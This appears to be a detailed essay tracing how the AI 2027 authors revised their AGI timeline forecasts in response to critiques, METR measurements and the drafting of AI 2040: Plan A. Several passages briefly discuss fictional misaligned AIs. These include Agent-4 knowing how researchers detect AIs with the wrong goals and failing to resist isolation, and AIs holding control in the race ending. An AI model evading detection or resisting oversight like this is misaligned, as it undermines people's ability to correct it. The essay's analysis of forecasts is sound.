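The problem was the accelerating version of the time horizon trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave this version a 45% chance and Jurkovic gave it 40%. Suppose the first doubling takes T months, and each later doubling takes d times as long as the previous one. Then n doublings take

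T × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d) months.

As n grows, dⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take only T ÷ (1 − d) months. The model's middle values were T = 4.5 and d = 0.9, which give 45 months. An AI that starts in April 2025 with a 15-minute time horizon would therefore reach an infinite one by about the end of 2028.

| Months after the start | Horizon if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Horizon if each doubling takes 10% less time |
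| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 18 | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| 27 | 16 hours | 104 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours (about 5 work years) |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

These figures leave out AIs speeding up research, which makes both columns grow faster in the full model.

The 45-month limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required one. Johnson tried starting the model at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. That is 60 billion times shorter, so the AI needs about 36 extra doublings. At a constant pace these would take over 13 years, but at the accelerating pace they delay reaching Lifland's 10-year threshold by only about eight months. In the full simulation, which mixes the versions, Johnson's change moved the median to 2035 but left the most likely date in mid-2026.

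The team admitted that it had implemented the accelerating trend in a "quick-and-dirty" way that didn't work for arbitrary starting points. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025), Lifland and Kokotajlo argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on what AIs can already do. By that rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years to double that horizon and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

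That resolves the sloth problem, but the forecast still depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15%, after only 30. The April model treated the 10% figure as certain and gave little reason for choosing it.

### Johnson's corrections

On 7 May 2025, Lifland added an update to the Lifland and Jurkovic forecast and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change. He also estimated how far each change moved the median date in the model's two methods.

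| Change | Time horizon method | Benchmarks and gaps method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowing for diminishing returns to AI research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Making acceleration more likely as horizons grow | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Adding uncertainty about how much of AI progress comes from software | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Raising software's share of progress from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
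| New forecast of growth in the research workforce | No change | 4 months later |
| New forecast of growth in computing power | No change | 2 months later |
| Adding uncertainty about the 10% | 1 month later | 1 month later |

The biggest change corrected the April version's assumption that if AIs made research eight times as fast, algorithms would also improve eight times as fast, however much the field had already discovered. The update assumed instead that each doubling of the total research effort to date produces the same amount of progress. If researchers have already put in 100 years of work, the next step of that size takes another 100 years of work, and the one after that takes 200. If AIs double the speed of research between the two steps, both steps take the same amount of time.

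Altogether, the update moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks and gaps method. The individual effects don't add up exactly to these 18- and 15-month shifts because Lifland estimated each from a separate batch of random simulations.

Johnson also argued that the model counted the same evidence twice. METR had found that time horizons were doubling faster in 2024 than before, and Lifland and Jurkovic cited this as a reason to expect further acceleration. But the model also included a separate assumption that AIs were already speeding up research, which could explain METR's finding by itself. Lifland replied, correctly, that these were two different processes and that both could be real, but a handful of data points can't count fully as evidence for both.

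Johnson thought the two sources of acceleration almost completely determined the result, and that an honest presentation would have made this its main point. Lifland agreed that the model could have been more rigorous, but guessed that a better one would have reached similar conclusions about whether AGI by 2027 was plausible.

### Running the model backwards

Titotal published a much longer critique in June 2025, after running the model backward to check it against what had already happened. The model implied that AI research in 2022 was going at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI help, which would mean that AI tools had been slowing researchers down. Jurkovic himself had guessed that the tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithms improve 3% to 30% faster.

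Titotal blamed an unjustified equation. Lifland later found that the code didn't do what he had intended. His middle estimates were that AI made algorithms improve about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025, and that a superhuman coder would make them improve 8.5 times as fast. The code filled in the values between by multiplying by a constant factor at each step, so the speed-up halfway to the superhuman coder was √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06.

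Lifland had meant to apply this method only to the gain from using AI, the part of the speed-up above 1. The gain rises from 0.1 to 7.5, so halfway it should be √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 0.87, for a total speed-up of 1.87. Because the April model counted algorithms as half of AI progress, the error made overall progress at the halfway point about 2 times as fast as in 2024, instead of 1.4 times. Fixing the error delayed the median by about nine months.

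The fix also made the accelerating trend fit past time horizons much better, but made the constant trend fit the earliest ones worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that the good fit was largely luck, since they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it and so missed the bug.

titotal also objected to a footnote in which Lifland and Jurkovic argued that the delay between finishing an AI and releasing it was shrinking, and that accounting for this would make the trend look even more like an accelerating one. A shrinking delay has the opposite effect. Suppose a company finishes one model seven months before release and the next only one month before, and releases them a year apart. The company took 18 months between finishing the two, so progress was slower than it looks from the release dates. Lifland withdrew the argument.

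### The graph and the benchmark

*AI 2027* included a graph of time horizons rising towards a superhuman coder in March 2027. When new models landed near its curve, Alexander and Kokotajlo cited this as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to tell. Titotal found that the timelines model hadn't produced the curve. According to the graph's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%.

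Lifland said he had meant to replace the curve with one from the model but ran out of time. The team later found that its code for the graph had also applied the acceleration to the wrong quantity. Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised, but pointed out that the curve rose faster during 2025 than a typical run of the model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. New AIs that kept up with the curve were therefore ahead of the model, so the team had understated its case. They conceded that such results were mostly evidence about how fast horizons were doubling, and much weaker evidence about whether the doublings were speeding up.

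Titotal also noticed that the simulation never used the S-shaped curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. The curve predicted that AIs would score about as well as the best human in 2026, but the forecasters entered their own date ranges instead. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. He said the curve had informed his estimate, and defended adjusting it by judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo clarified the text and agreed that the RE-Bench part of the model had little point. They dropped that part when they replaced the model in December 2025.

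Neither discovery changed the forecast much, since the graph wasn't part of the model and the RE-Bench curve hadn't affected the results. But readers had good reason to trust the forecast less once they knew how much of it came from judgement, and the team added a disclaimer saying so.

### What the authors rejected

Lifland and Kokotajlo rejected titotal's main criticism, that they had given far too much weight to accelerating time horizons. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they said they should have given acceleration more than 45%. They argued that an AI much better than people at everything could complete tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. A time horizon that doubles at a constant pace never becomes infinite, so the trend must speed up at some point if such an AI ever arrives.

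Titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable, since a person given an immense amount of time could accomplish a great deal. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Lifland measures a task by how long it takes a person, and an AI only has to be reliable at everything people can do, however long it takes them, to have an infinite horizon.

Even on Lifland's definition, the argument only shows that the trend must accelerate eventually. The forecast depends on it accelerating between tasks of 15 minutes and tasks of perhaps 10 years. The original write-up acknowledged that infinite horizons might have little bearing on this range.

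Lifland's other argument, that long projects all depend on the same few planning and error-correcting skills, applies more directly. To test his intuitions, he estimated how hard various doublings would be without first working out what his answers implied. His estimates implied that each doubling took about 7% less effort than the last between tasks of a few hours and tasks of a few weeks, and 30% less between weeks and years. He didn't consider this strong evidence, but it suggests that the April model accelerated too quickly at short horizons and too slowly at long ones.

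Titotal also showed that METR's data couldn't determine which growth curve was right. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted the measurements about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached only a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed and said they liked this part of the critique. This problem is more damaging than the bug, which they could fix in an afternoon, because finding the right curve would take more years of data.

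Their remaining disagreement was about whether to use such a model at all. Titotal thought people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with neither strong theory nor a good record behind it. Lifland answered that people have to make those decisions anyway. Someone choosing whether to go to law school has to make some assumption about AGI, and ignoring the subject amounts to assuming it is far away. This is a good reason to make a rough estimate, but it doesn't make any particular estimate accurate.

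### Lifland's median moves to 2033

In the time horizon method, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. Johnson's corrections account for 18 months of that change, and the bug titotal found accounts for the other nine. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland's earlier guess to Johnson was therefore only partly right, because AGI by 2027 remained plausible but the model gave it much less support.

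Lifland's own forecast didn't automatically change with the model's. He relied more on the benchmarks and gaps method, where Johnson's corrections had a slightly smaller effect, and he made further adjustments for things neither method covered. In his first reply to titotal, in June 2025, he wrote that the critique wasn't strong enough to move the team's overall median significantly. He later crossed this out and wrote that a significant move was plausible.

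In July 2025 his median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033. He attributed the change to the corrections to the model and to evidence of "downlift", the possibility that AI tools slow developers down. This evidence was almost certainly a METR experiment published that month, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

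The experiment matters because the model included a slight AI speedup of research in early 2025 that would grow over time. If the real effect was close to zero or negative, the model's starting point was too high. But the experiment tested early-2025 tools with people who knew their code unusually well, so it is weaker evidence about later tools or unfamiliar work.

Lifland didn't say how much of the two-year change came from the experiment and how much from the corrections, but there are numbers from before and after it, and critics are named among the causes. The writing contributed indirectly, because the story's popularity brought the model to titotal's attention. Titotal had planned to dismiss *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading.

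### One leading company or several

Anyone can prove that a model contains a bug by running its code, but a critic of a story can usually only point out a missing mechanism and argue that it would change what happens next. An author can accept that criticism without changing any numbers.

In the review published by MIRI, Max Harms objected that AI 2027 puts a single company, OpenBrain, months ahead of its American rivals. He thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together and would stay that way, because researchers change jobs and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. OpenAI had once been clearly ahead, and these leaks had helped others catch up. In the story, OpenBrain keeps its strongest AIs to itself, but Harms expected companies to keep releasing their best models because they need to attract investors and staff.

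The team replied that most industries have a technological leader, even if only by a few months, and that a small lead would become a large one during takeoff. If AI improves algorithms 25 times as fast as people could, a company's two-month lead is worth about four years of human research. This answer is reasonable if the company can keep its discoveries secret, but if they leak as quickly as Harms expected, its rivals will get much of the same benefit.

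His objection is most serious for the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain can pause for a few months because its nearest serious competitor, in China, is a few months behind. If two American rivals were only weeks behind, the committee would have to stop all three companies, or one of the rivals would build superintelligence first.

Lifland came to expect a closer race, but he told Filan that it had already looked closer by the time *AI 2027* came out, before Harms's review. So he probably changed his view because of events rather than Harms's argument. He didn't attach a probability to the change.

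### Other things the story left out

*AI 2027* left out President Trump's tariffs, which the writer Azeem Azhar estimated could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15% to 17%. The *AI 2027* team accepted the estimate but answered that the computation used to train the largest AIs was growing about fourfold every year. At that rate, a 17% setback would take about six weeks to make up. The team allowed for a delay of perhaps a few months and did not change its forecast.

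Steve Newman, a software engineer, objected to the speed of takeoff. AI 2027 had estimated that people alone would need about a hundred years to get from a superhuman coder to full superintelligence, and that AIs would do it in about one. Newman pointed out that this speedup is possible only if nearly every part of the research gets faster. If AIs do 95% of the work 250 times as fast and the other 5% stays at human speed, a hundred years of research still takes more than five years.

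The team endorsed an answer from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that once AIs are better than the best human researchers at everything, none of the research is left for people to do slowly. The remaining bottleneck is the computing power needed for experiments, and he thought AIs with much better judgement might get more than a hundred times as much out of the same experiments. The disagreement is then about how much good judgement can make up for scarce chips, which neither side could measure.

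*comments on ai 2027*, a LessWrong post, raised a similar problem with the benchmarks and gaps method. In the past, people had crossed the gaps they knew about only to discover new ones. One of the forecasters replied that earlier benchmarks had more obviously fallen short of real work, but agreed that people had once made the same mistake about chess, by assuming that a machine would need general intelligence to play it well. The model already included a few months for gaps nobody had thought of.

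The computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that Agent-4, one of the story's main characters, does nothing while researchers cut it off from the memory it shares with its copies. Agent-4 helps to run the company's computer security and knows how researchers detect AIs with the wrong goals, so it should realise that they have caught it. Kokotajlo called this a good objection, but said he had thought of it before publication and decided to keep the plot. He suggested that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at office politics, or that the committee might act before it finds out. He later listed Agent-4's weak resistance among his own complaints about the story. Since he already knew about the problem, Dai's comment probably didn't change his mind.

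In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the leading AI in the story becomes almost godlike while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly improves. He argued that a world advanced enough to produce the race ending's biological weapon should also have far better ways to clean the air, detect new diseases and protect people from infection. It should also have more secure software, and people could use their own AIs to guard against manipulation.

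This would make a sudden takeover harder if people control the defences. In the race ending, people have already handed most of the economy and government to AIs with the wrong goals, and those AIs would presumably run the defences too. Buterin's argument is therefore strongest in a world with many independent AIs, which is closer to what Harms expected than to the published story. None of the authors seems to have changed a probability because of the argument. It also gave Lifland no reason to change his date for AGI, since it concerns what happens afterwards.

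### Few rival stories

Lifland told Filan that one purpose of a concrete scenario was to give other people something to disagree with and build on. The team ran a contest to encourage alternative scenarios. Soon after AI 2027 came out, a writer called Yitzi wrote one in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s.

The team said this could happen, and that its medians were later than 2027 partly because of shocks like these, each too unlikely to include in the story. The mechanisms Yitzi added were missing from the story, but the team's forecasts already accounted for them, so it had no reason to change its dates.

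Titotal also wrote "Slopworld", a scenario for the contest. Lifland and Kokotajlo praised and recommended it, but noted that titotal said it wasn't a forecast. That makes it less useful as a rival to *AI 2027*, because titotal wouldn't be wrong if events turned out differently. Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternatives appeared.

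## AI 2027: revisions of the dates after publication

At the end of July 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2033. Both men moved their medians later during the rest of 2025 and earlier again in 2026, while the plot of *AI 2027* stayed the same. The team spent part of this time writing its next scenario, but it gave public reasons for most of the new dates. The revisions therefore give a rough idea of how much models and events can change the same people's forecasts.

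| Time | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | No new figure | A colleague's reading of progress in 2025 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than the story. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, adjusted by judgement |
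| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The same |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Fast progress in AI coding |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | New ways of estimating the date |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |

Lifland's AC median moved by about a year and a half. The gap of four and a half years between his AGI date from January 2026 and his AC date from April overstates the change, because the two dates are for different milestones.

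### Slower than the story

Kokotajlo first revised his forecast after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly good reasons to expect very fast progress that year, with AIs possibly reaching a time horizon of eight hours at a 50% success rate by August. Instead, the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Progress had sped up, but without a very large jump, even though companies had trained several much bigger models.

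Kokotajlo broadly agreed and gave a median of about the end of 2029. He moved his median later even though progress was faster that year than before, because he had expected even faster progress. A colleague and the news both contributed to the change, as they had in February.

In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo gave his forecast as "around 2030" and said that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. He was already comparing events with the scenario three months before the team properly graded its predictions.

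### The December 2025 model

On 30 December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its separate timelines and takeoff models with a single one, the AI Futures Model, which has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** This stage refines the time horizon method from April 2025, with AC as the target.
2. **Automating research taste.** AIs that can do all the coding still have to learn which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher.
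3. **The intelligence explosion.** AIs improve themselves without human researchers. Depending on the inputs, they might reach superintelligence within months or stall until companies get more chips.

With all of Lifland's inputs at their middle values, the time horizon method from April 2025 puts the superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings speed up and in September 2028 if they don't. The new model, also with his middle values, puts it in December 2031, about five years later than the first date and a little over three years later than the second.

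The group divided the five-year gap roughly as follows:

- Two years came from giving AI less credit for speeding up research before it can do all the coding.
- One year came from new estimates of the inputs, mostly those for time horizons.
- One year came from expecting slower growth in the leading company's computing power and workforce.
- One year came from counting the computing power that experiments need. The old model had treated labour as the only input to better software.

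The only new evidence the group identified in the list was that time horizons at an 80% success rate had grown more slowly than expected, which accounted for about seven months. Critics were partly responsible for the improvements. The two-year item combines the diminishing returns that Johnson had pointed out with smaller speed-ups before full automation. About half of the reduction in speed-ups came from fixing the bug that titotal's critique had exposed.

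The predicted takeoff also became slower. In the old model, each doubling of the speed-up that AIs give to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's middle case, if only research taste is improving, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take about eight months at the old ratio and 22 months at the new one. The forecasters were very unsure of the new ratio, and in 38% of the simulations the doublings still got faster.

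### Adjusting the model by judgement

Both forecasters adjusted the model's result. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median for AC in late 2030, but he chose mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. (The group later gave his starting point as early 2032.) He had made the same kind of adjustment to the April 2025 model and was now glad he had. For AGI, he chose a date about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out AIs automating chip production and the wider economy.

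Kokotajlo noticed that his intuitions conflicted with the model. He still expected "basically the same sequence of events described in AI 2027", perhaps taking a year or two longer. But he thought these intuitions, which the story may have strengthened, were probably wrong, so he mostly went with the model.

Kokotajlo still gave his intuitions some weight because they had served him well over the years. His example was *What 2026 looks like*, which he called basically entirely intuition-based, and its success was a small part of his case for trusting his intuitions about the next scenario. That description is hard to reconcile with his 2022 account, in which he said existing trends and models had been the skeleton of the story.

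He also wrote that he would move his forecast earlier if benchmark trends continued at their current pace or AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, but he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He had some private information and expected to move his forecast somewhat earlier once he knew more.

### What the newspapers compared

Within weeks, the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for AI catastrophe. The AI Futures Project responded that these articles had got several things wrong.

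The authors had never been confident of 2027, although some of the articles implied that they had. It was their modal year, and the median forecasts for AGI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Astral Codex Ten had explained the difference between the mode and the median at the launch, and the team added a note about it to the foreword of *AI 2027* on 22 November 2025, before the articles appeared.

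Most of the articles also compared the old mode with the date that the new model gives when every input is set to its middle value. That date is neither a mode nor a median, and it can be quite different from the median of the full simulation. The model's website also showed results for Lifland's inputs by default, and journalists took them for Kokotajlo's view even though the site labeled them. The group later switched the default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

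Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about two and a half years later than at publication, and Lifland's was about three and a half years later. The newspapers were therefore right that the forecasts had moved later, but wrong that the authors had confidently predicted 2027 and then withdrawn the prediction. The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and the story's title probably added to the confusion.

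### Grading the story

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027 in February 2026 and described the method in four steps. The forecaster writes a detailed account of the future, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it and how fast, and shifts the rest of the forecast to match.

For each measurable prediction, they calculated how fast reality was moving compared with the story. Some of the results were:

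| Measure | In the story | In reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, the graders put progress at about 65% of the story's pace. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within each category before averaging across categories. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75%.

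In AI 2027, takeoff begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32, so takeoff begins in late 2027 and, by the same calculation, ends in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030. This start was earlier than Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation at the time, but the takeoff was twice as long as he expected.

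The lowest grade was for uplift, which here means how much AI speeds up research on better AI software. A critic pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, uplift had made only 17% of the predicted progress, and that the 65% came mostly from measures less closely tied to what AI can do in practice. The AI Futures Project replied that the uplift grade was arguably too harsh, because METR's experiment had persuaded the team after publication that it had overestimated uplift in early 2025. AI had improved a good deal since then, but mostly by catching up with the story's starting point.

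Using a single speed also assumes that events will happen in the order AI 2027 predicted, and changing the speed cannot correct a wrong prediction about what a government will do. The scenario has China merging its AI projects and making computing power a national priority by August 2026. The team thought it would probably have heard if this had happened.

### The reversal of early 2026

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's AC median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier, which puts them at roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033.

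The AI Futures Project gave mostly technical reasons. METR had released a new version of its time horizon measurements, and newly tested models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Both forecasters had thought the horizon was doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to four months and Lifland to four and a half. If ten doublings remain, Kokotajlo's change alone moves the forecast 15 months earlier.

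Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought AC would need from three years of work to one. He changed this input to his forecasting model because of an impression, not a measurement, and the change removed about one and a half doublings, or six months at his new pace.

The reversal fits what he had said in December about benchmark trends. Anthropic's revenue had also been rising about tenfold a year and was now in the range of $10 billion. Since he had named these signs in advance, there is less reason to suspect that he came up with the explanation afterwards.

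The group listed the grading near the end of its reasons, introducing it with "additionally". At 65% of the story's pace, AC would arrive in 2028, close to Kokotajlo's new median. The group didn't say how much the grading had changed anyone's forecast.

### One month from the story

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* of 16 August, which Brendan Halstead wrote with Lifland and Kokotajlo, reported little change. Kokotajlo's AC median moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030, each about half a year earlier. Part of this shift may come from the forecasts' new assumption that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, rather than from a change of mind. Halstead's own median was January 2029.

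The more important change was in the methods. Estimating the date from time horizons had always been difficult because nobody knew which horizon corresponds to AC, so the group added two other methods. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other uses coding uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up programmers.

The simplest form of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo thought that AI was making programmers twice as fast (a gain of 1 over their normal speed), that AC would correspond to 20 times as fast (a gain of 19), and that the gain was doubling every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The full model gave an earlier date, partly because the gain doubles faster as AIs take over more of the tasks.

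The present uplift from AI is uncertain. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought its study underestimated the effect because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April reported about four times. Kokotajlo's estimate of two times falls between these figures and is based on his judgement.

He was struck that the three methods gave almost the same date for AC. The grading gave a similar date. The team now estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, and 75% would mean AC in mid-2027. He therefore adopted the model's forecast with slightly more confidence and moved it one month earlier to account for *AI 2027*.

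That one-month shift is the only change to a date that either author has both attributed to the story and quantified. It came from comparing the finished text with events, not from writing it. Even this shift may count some evidence twice, because the grading uses revenue, time horizons and uplift, which the other three methods also rely on.

### November 2026

METR published its findings on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its central estimate was that Anthropic's pace had doubled on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models.

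Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues worked out what METR's estimates meant for their forecasts. They took METR's guess that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration to mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. (If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that on a multiplicative scale, AI's effect is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) In August, even the model with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

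They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways:

- Extending the recent rate of improvement in AIs' research taste gave July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027.
- Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only the model's simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 gave a median of February 2027.

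The last of these is the least convincing. If fewer than 4% of the simulations match what happened, the ones that do have the most extreme inputs, and the forecaster is relying on a model that has just failed badly. The team couldn't say with confidence why it had failed. The other three don't have this problem, but two of them depend on information from the same company.

The authors now gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028 and thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027. Kokotajlo's previous median for a superhuman AI researcher was the end of 2028, so his forecast had moved at least a year earlier. Lifland's had moved at least two years earlier in less than three months. In August his median for AC was January 2030, and AC should come before a superhuman AI researcher, so his median for the researcher can't have been earlier than that.

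Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought this revision went in the right direction but too far, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought people shouldn't have needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues against the revision in more detail. METR's findings on whether AI speeds up AI research don't show that an automated AI researcher would soon become better than experts in every other field, where progress might depend on collecting data from the outside world. This is a strong objection to the AGI forecast, but it doesn't affect the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher.

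His second objection affects both. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the main cause, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli guessed that this extra computing power mattered about as much as AI's help. If the two contributed equally to the whole acceleration, AI's help would be making progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

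Tadepalli also distrusted employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees had reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. He calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AIs. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep their best AIs, the typical answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their computing power, which he calculated was equivalent to a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

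These objections weaken the case that AI is already driving its own progress. They weaken the estimate from research taste less, because it depends only on the recent pace continuing, whatever the cause. Someone who accepts METR's central figure but attributes it to experiments could still expect a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, as long as Anthropic can keep getting the computing power.

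In this revision the team used the story only for comparison. It calculated that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, that measure had still been far behind the story's other measures, and the average of them all had put real progress at about three-quarters of the story's pace.

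## AI 2040: Plan A and the changes made while writing it

The AI Futures Project spent most of a year writing another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, while its forecast dates were moving back and forth. In the scenario, published on 9 July 2026, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's announcement, *AI 2040* (2026), calls this a recommendation, not a prediction, though the team thinks it plausible enough to aim for.

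Thomas Larsen was the lead author, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dean, Halstead and Greenblatt wrote it with him. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), Kokotajlo came up with many of the core ideas, Dean led the research on verification, and Halstead led the modelling of secret AI projects.

AI 2040: Plan A is hard to use as evidence of how writing affects beliefs because it is a recommendation, and its authors knew roughly how the story had to end. But they documented one change while they were still drafting, nine months before publication.

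### Slowing down until 2040

The story's 2027 and 2028 resemble 2026, with stronger AI agents and richer companies, but AI still can't automate coding. By the 2028 election AI is the main issue, and in 2029 the president has five options:

- **Plan D:** do nothing, and let the companies race.
- **Plan C:** spend America's lead of a few months on safety, but stay ahead of China.
- **Plan B:** do the same, and also hold China back, for example by sabotage.
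- **Plan S:** shut AI development down.
- **Plan A:** make a deal with China in which each side can check what the other is doing.

Under Plan A, both countries declare where their AI chips are and inspect each other's data centres. Companies pause for about six months, then continue cautiously, publishing their research as they go. In the mid-2030s they pause again once AIs match top human experts, and use those AIs to work on alignment. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and everyone lives well on a dividend from enormous economic growth. In 2040 humanity hands the AIs final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

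The countries keep building chips throughout, so a race that restarted in 2033 would go much faster than one in 2029. To prevent this, each side can destroy the other's new data centres, either with a remote kill switch or because they are in a third country. In Kokotajlo's example, the American centres are in Mongolia and the Chinese ones are in Canada.

### The missing verification technology

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) describes the change the team made while drafting the plan. The team had wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either reached the superhuman coder milestone. At that point in the draft, it realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which didn't exist. It therefore added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, borrowing the name of the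 American crash programme for covid vaccines. The team reported that writing out the plan "changed our current policy priorities".

A story was good at exposing this problem because its events have dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the verification technology would take one to two years to get ready. In the published story, the deal begins in 2029, about a year before AI automates coding, so someone has to start building the technology in 2027 or 2028, before there is any deal to verify. An abstract proposal can list a treaty and its verification together without anyone noticing that work on verification has to begin long before the treaty does.

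In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a podcast interview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the host suggested that Plan A requires verification technology that doesn't yet exist at scale. Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing that a deal would be possible without it but more expensive. He said inspectors could go to every data centre today and check by hand that the chips were cold and switched off, but those chips would earn nothing during the six to 18 months it would take to set up monitored data centres. If verification devices already existed, engineers could quickly alter the old data centres so that they kept serving customers but couldn't do large training runs. Kokotajlo put the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars.

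This is some of the best evidence on record that writing a scenario can change its authors' views. The team named writing as the cause while it was still working on the scenario, and identified a specific missing mechanism. However, it didn't say what its priorities had been before, or how much higher it now ranked verification. It already knew that a treaty would need enforcement, since its abandoned ending for *AI 2027* included one enforced by controlling computing power. So the team may have learned from the draft mainly when work on verification had to start. The example also comes from an essay urging other people to write scenarios, so the team probably chose the best case it had.

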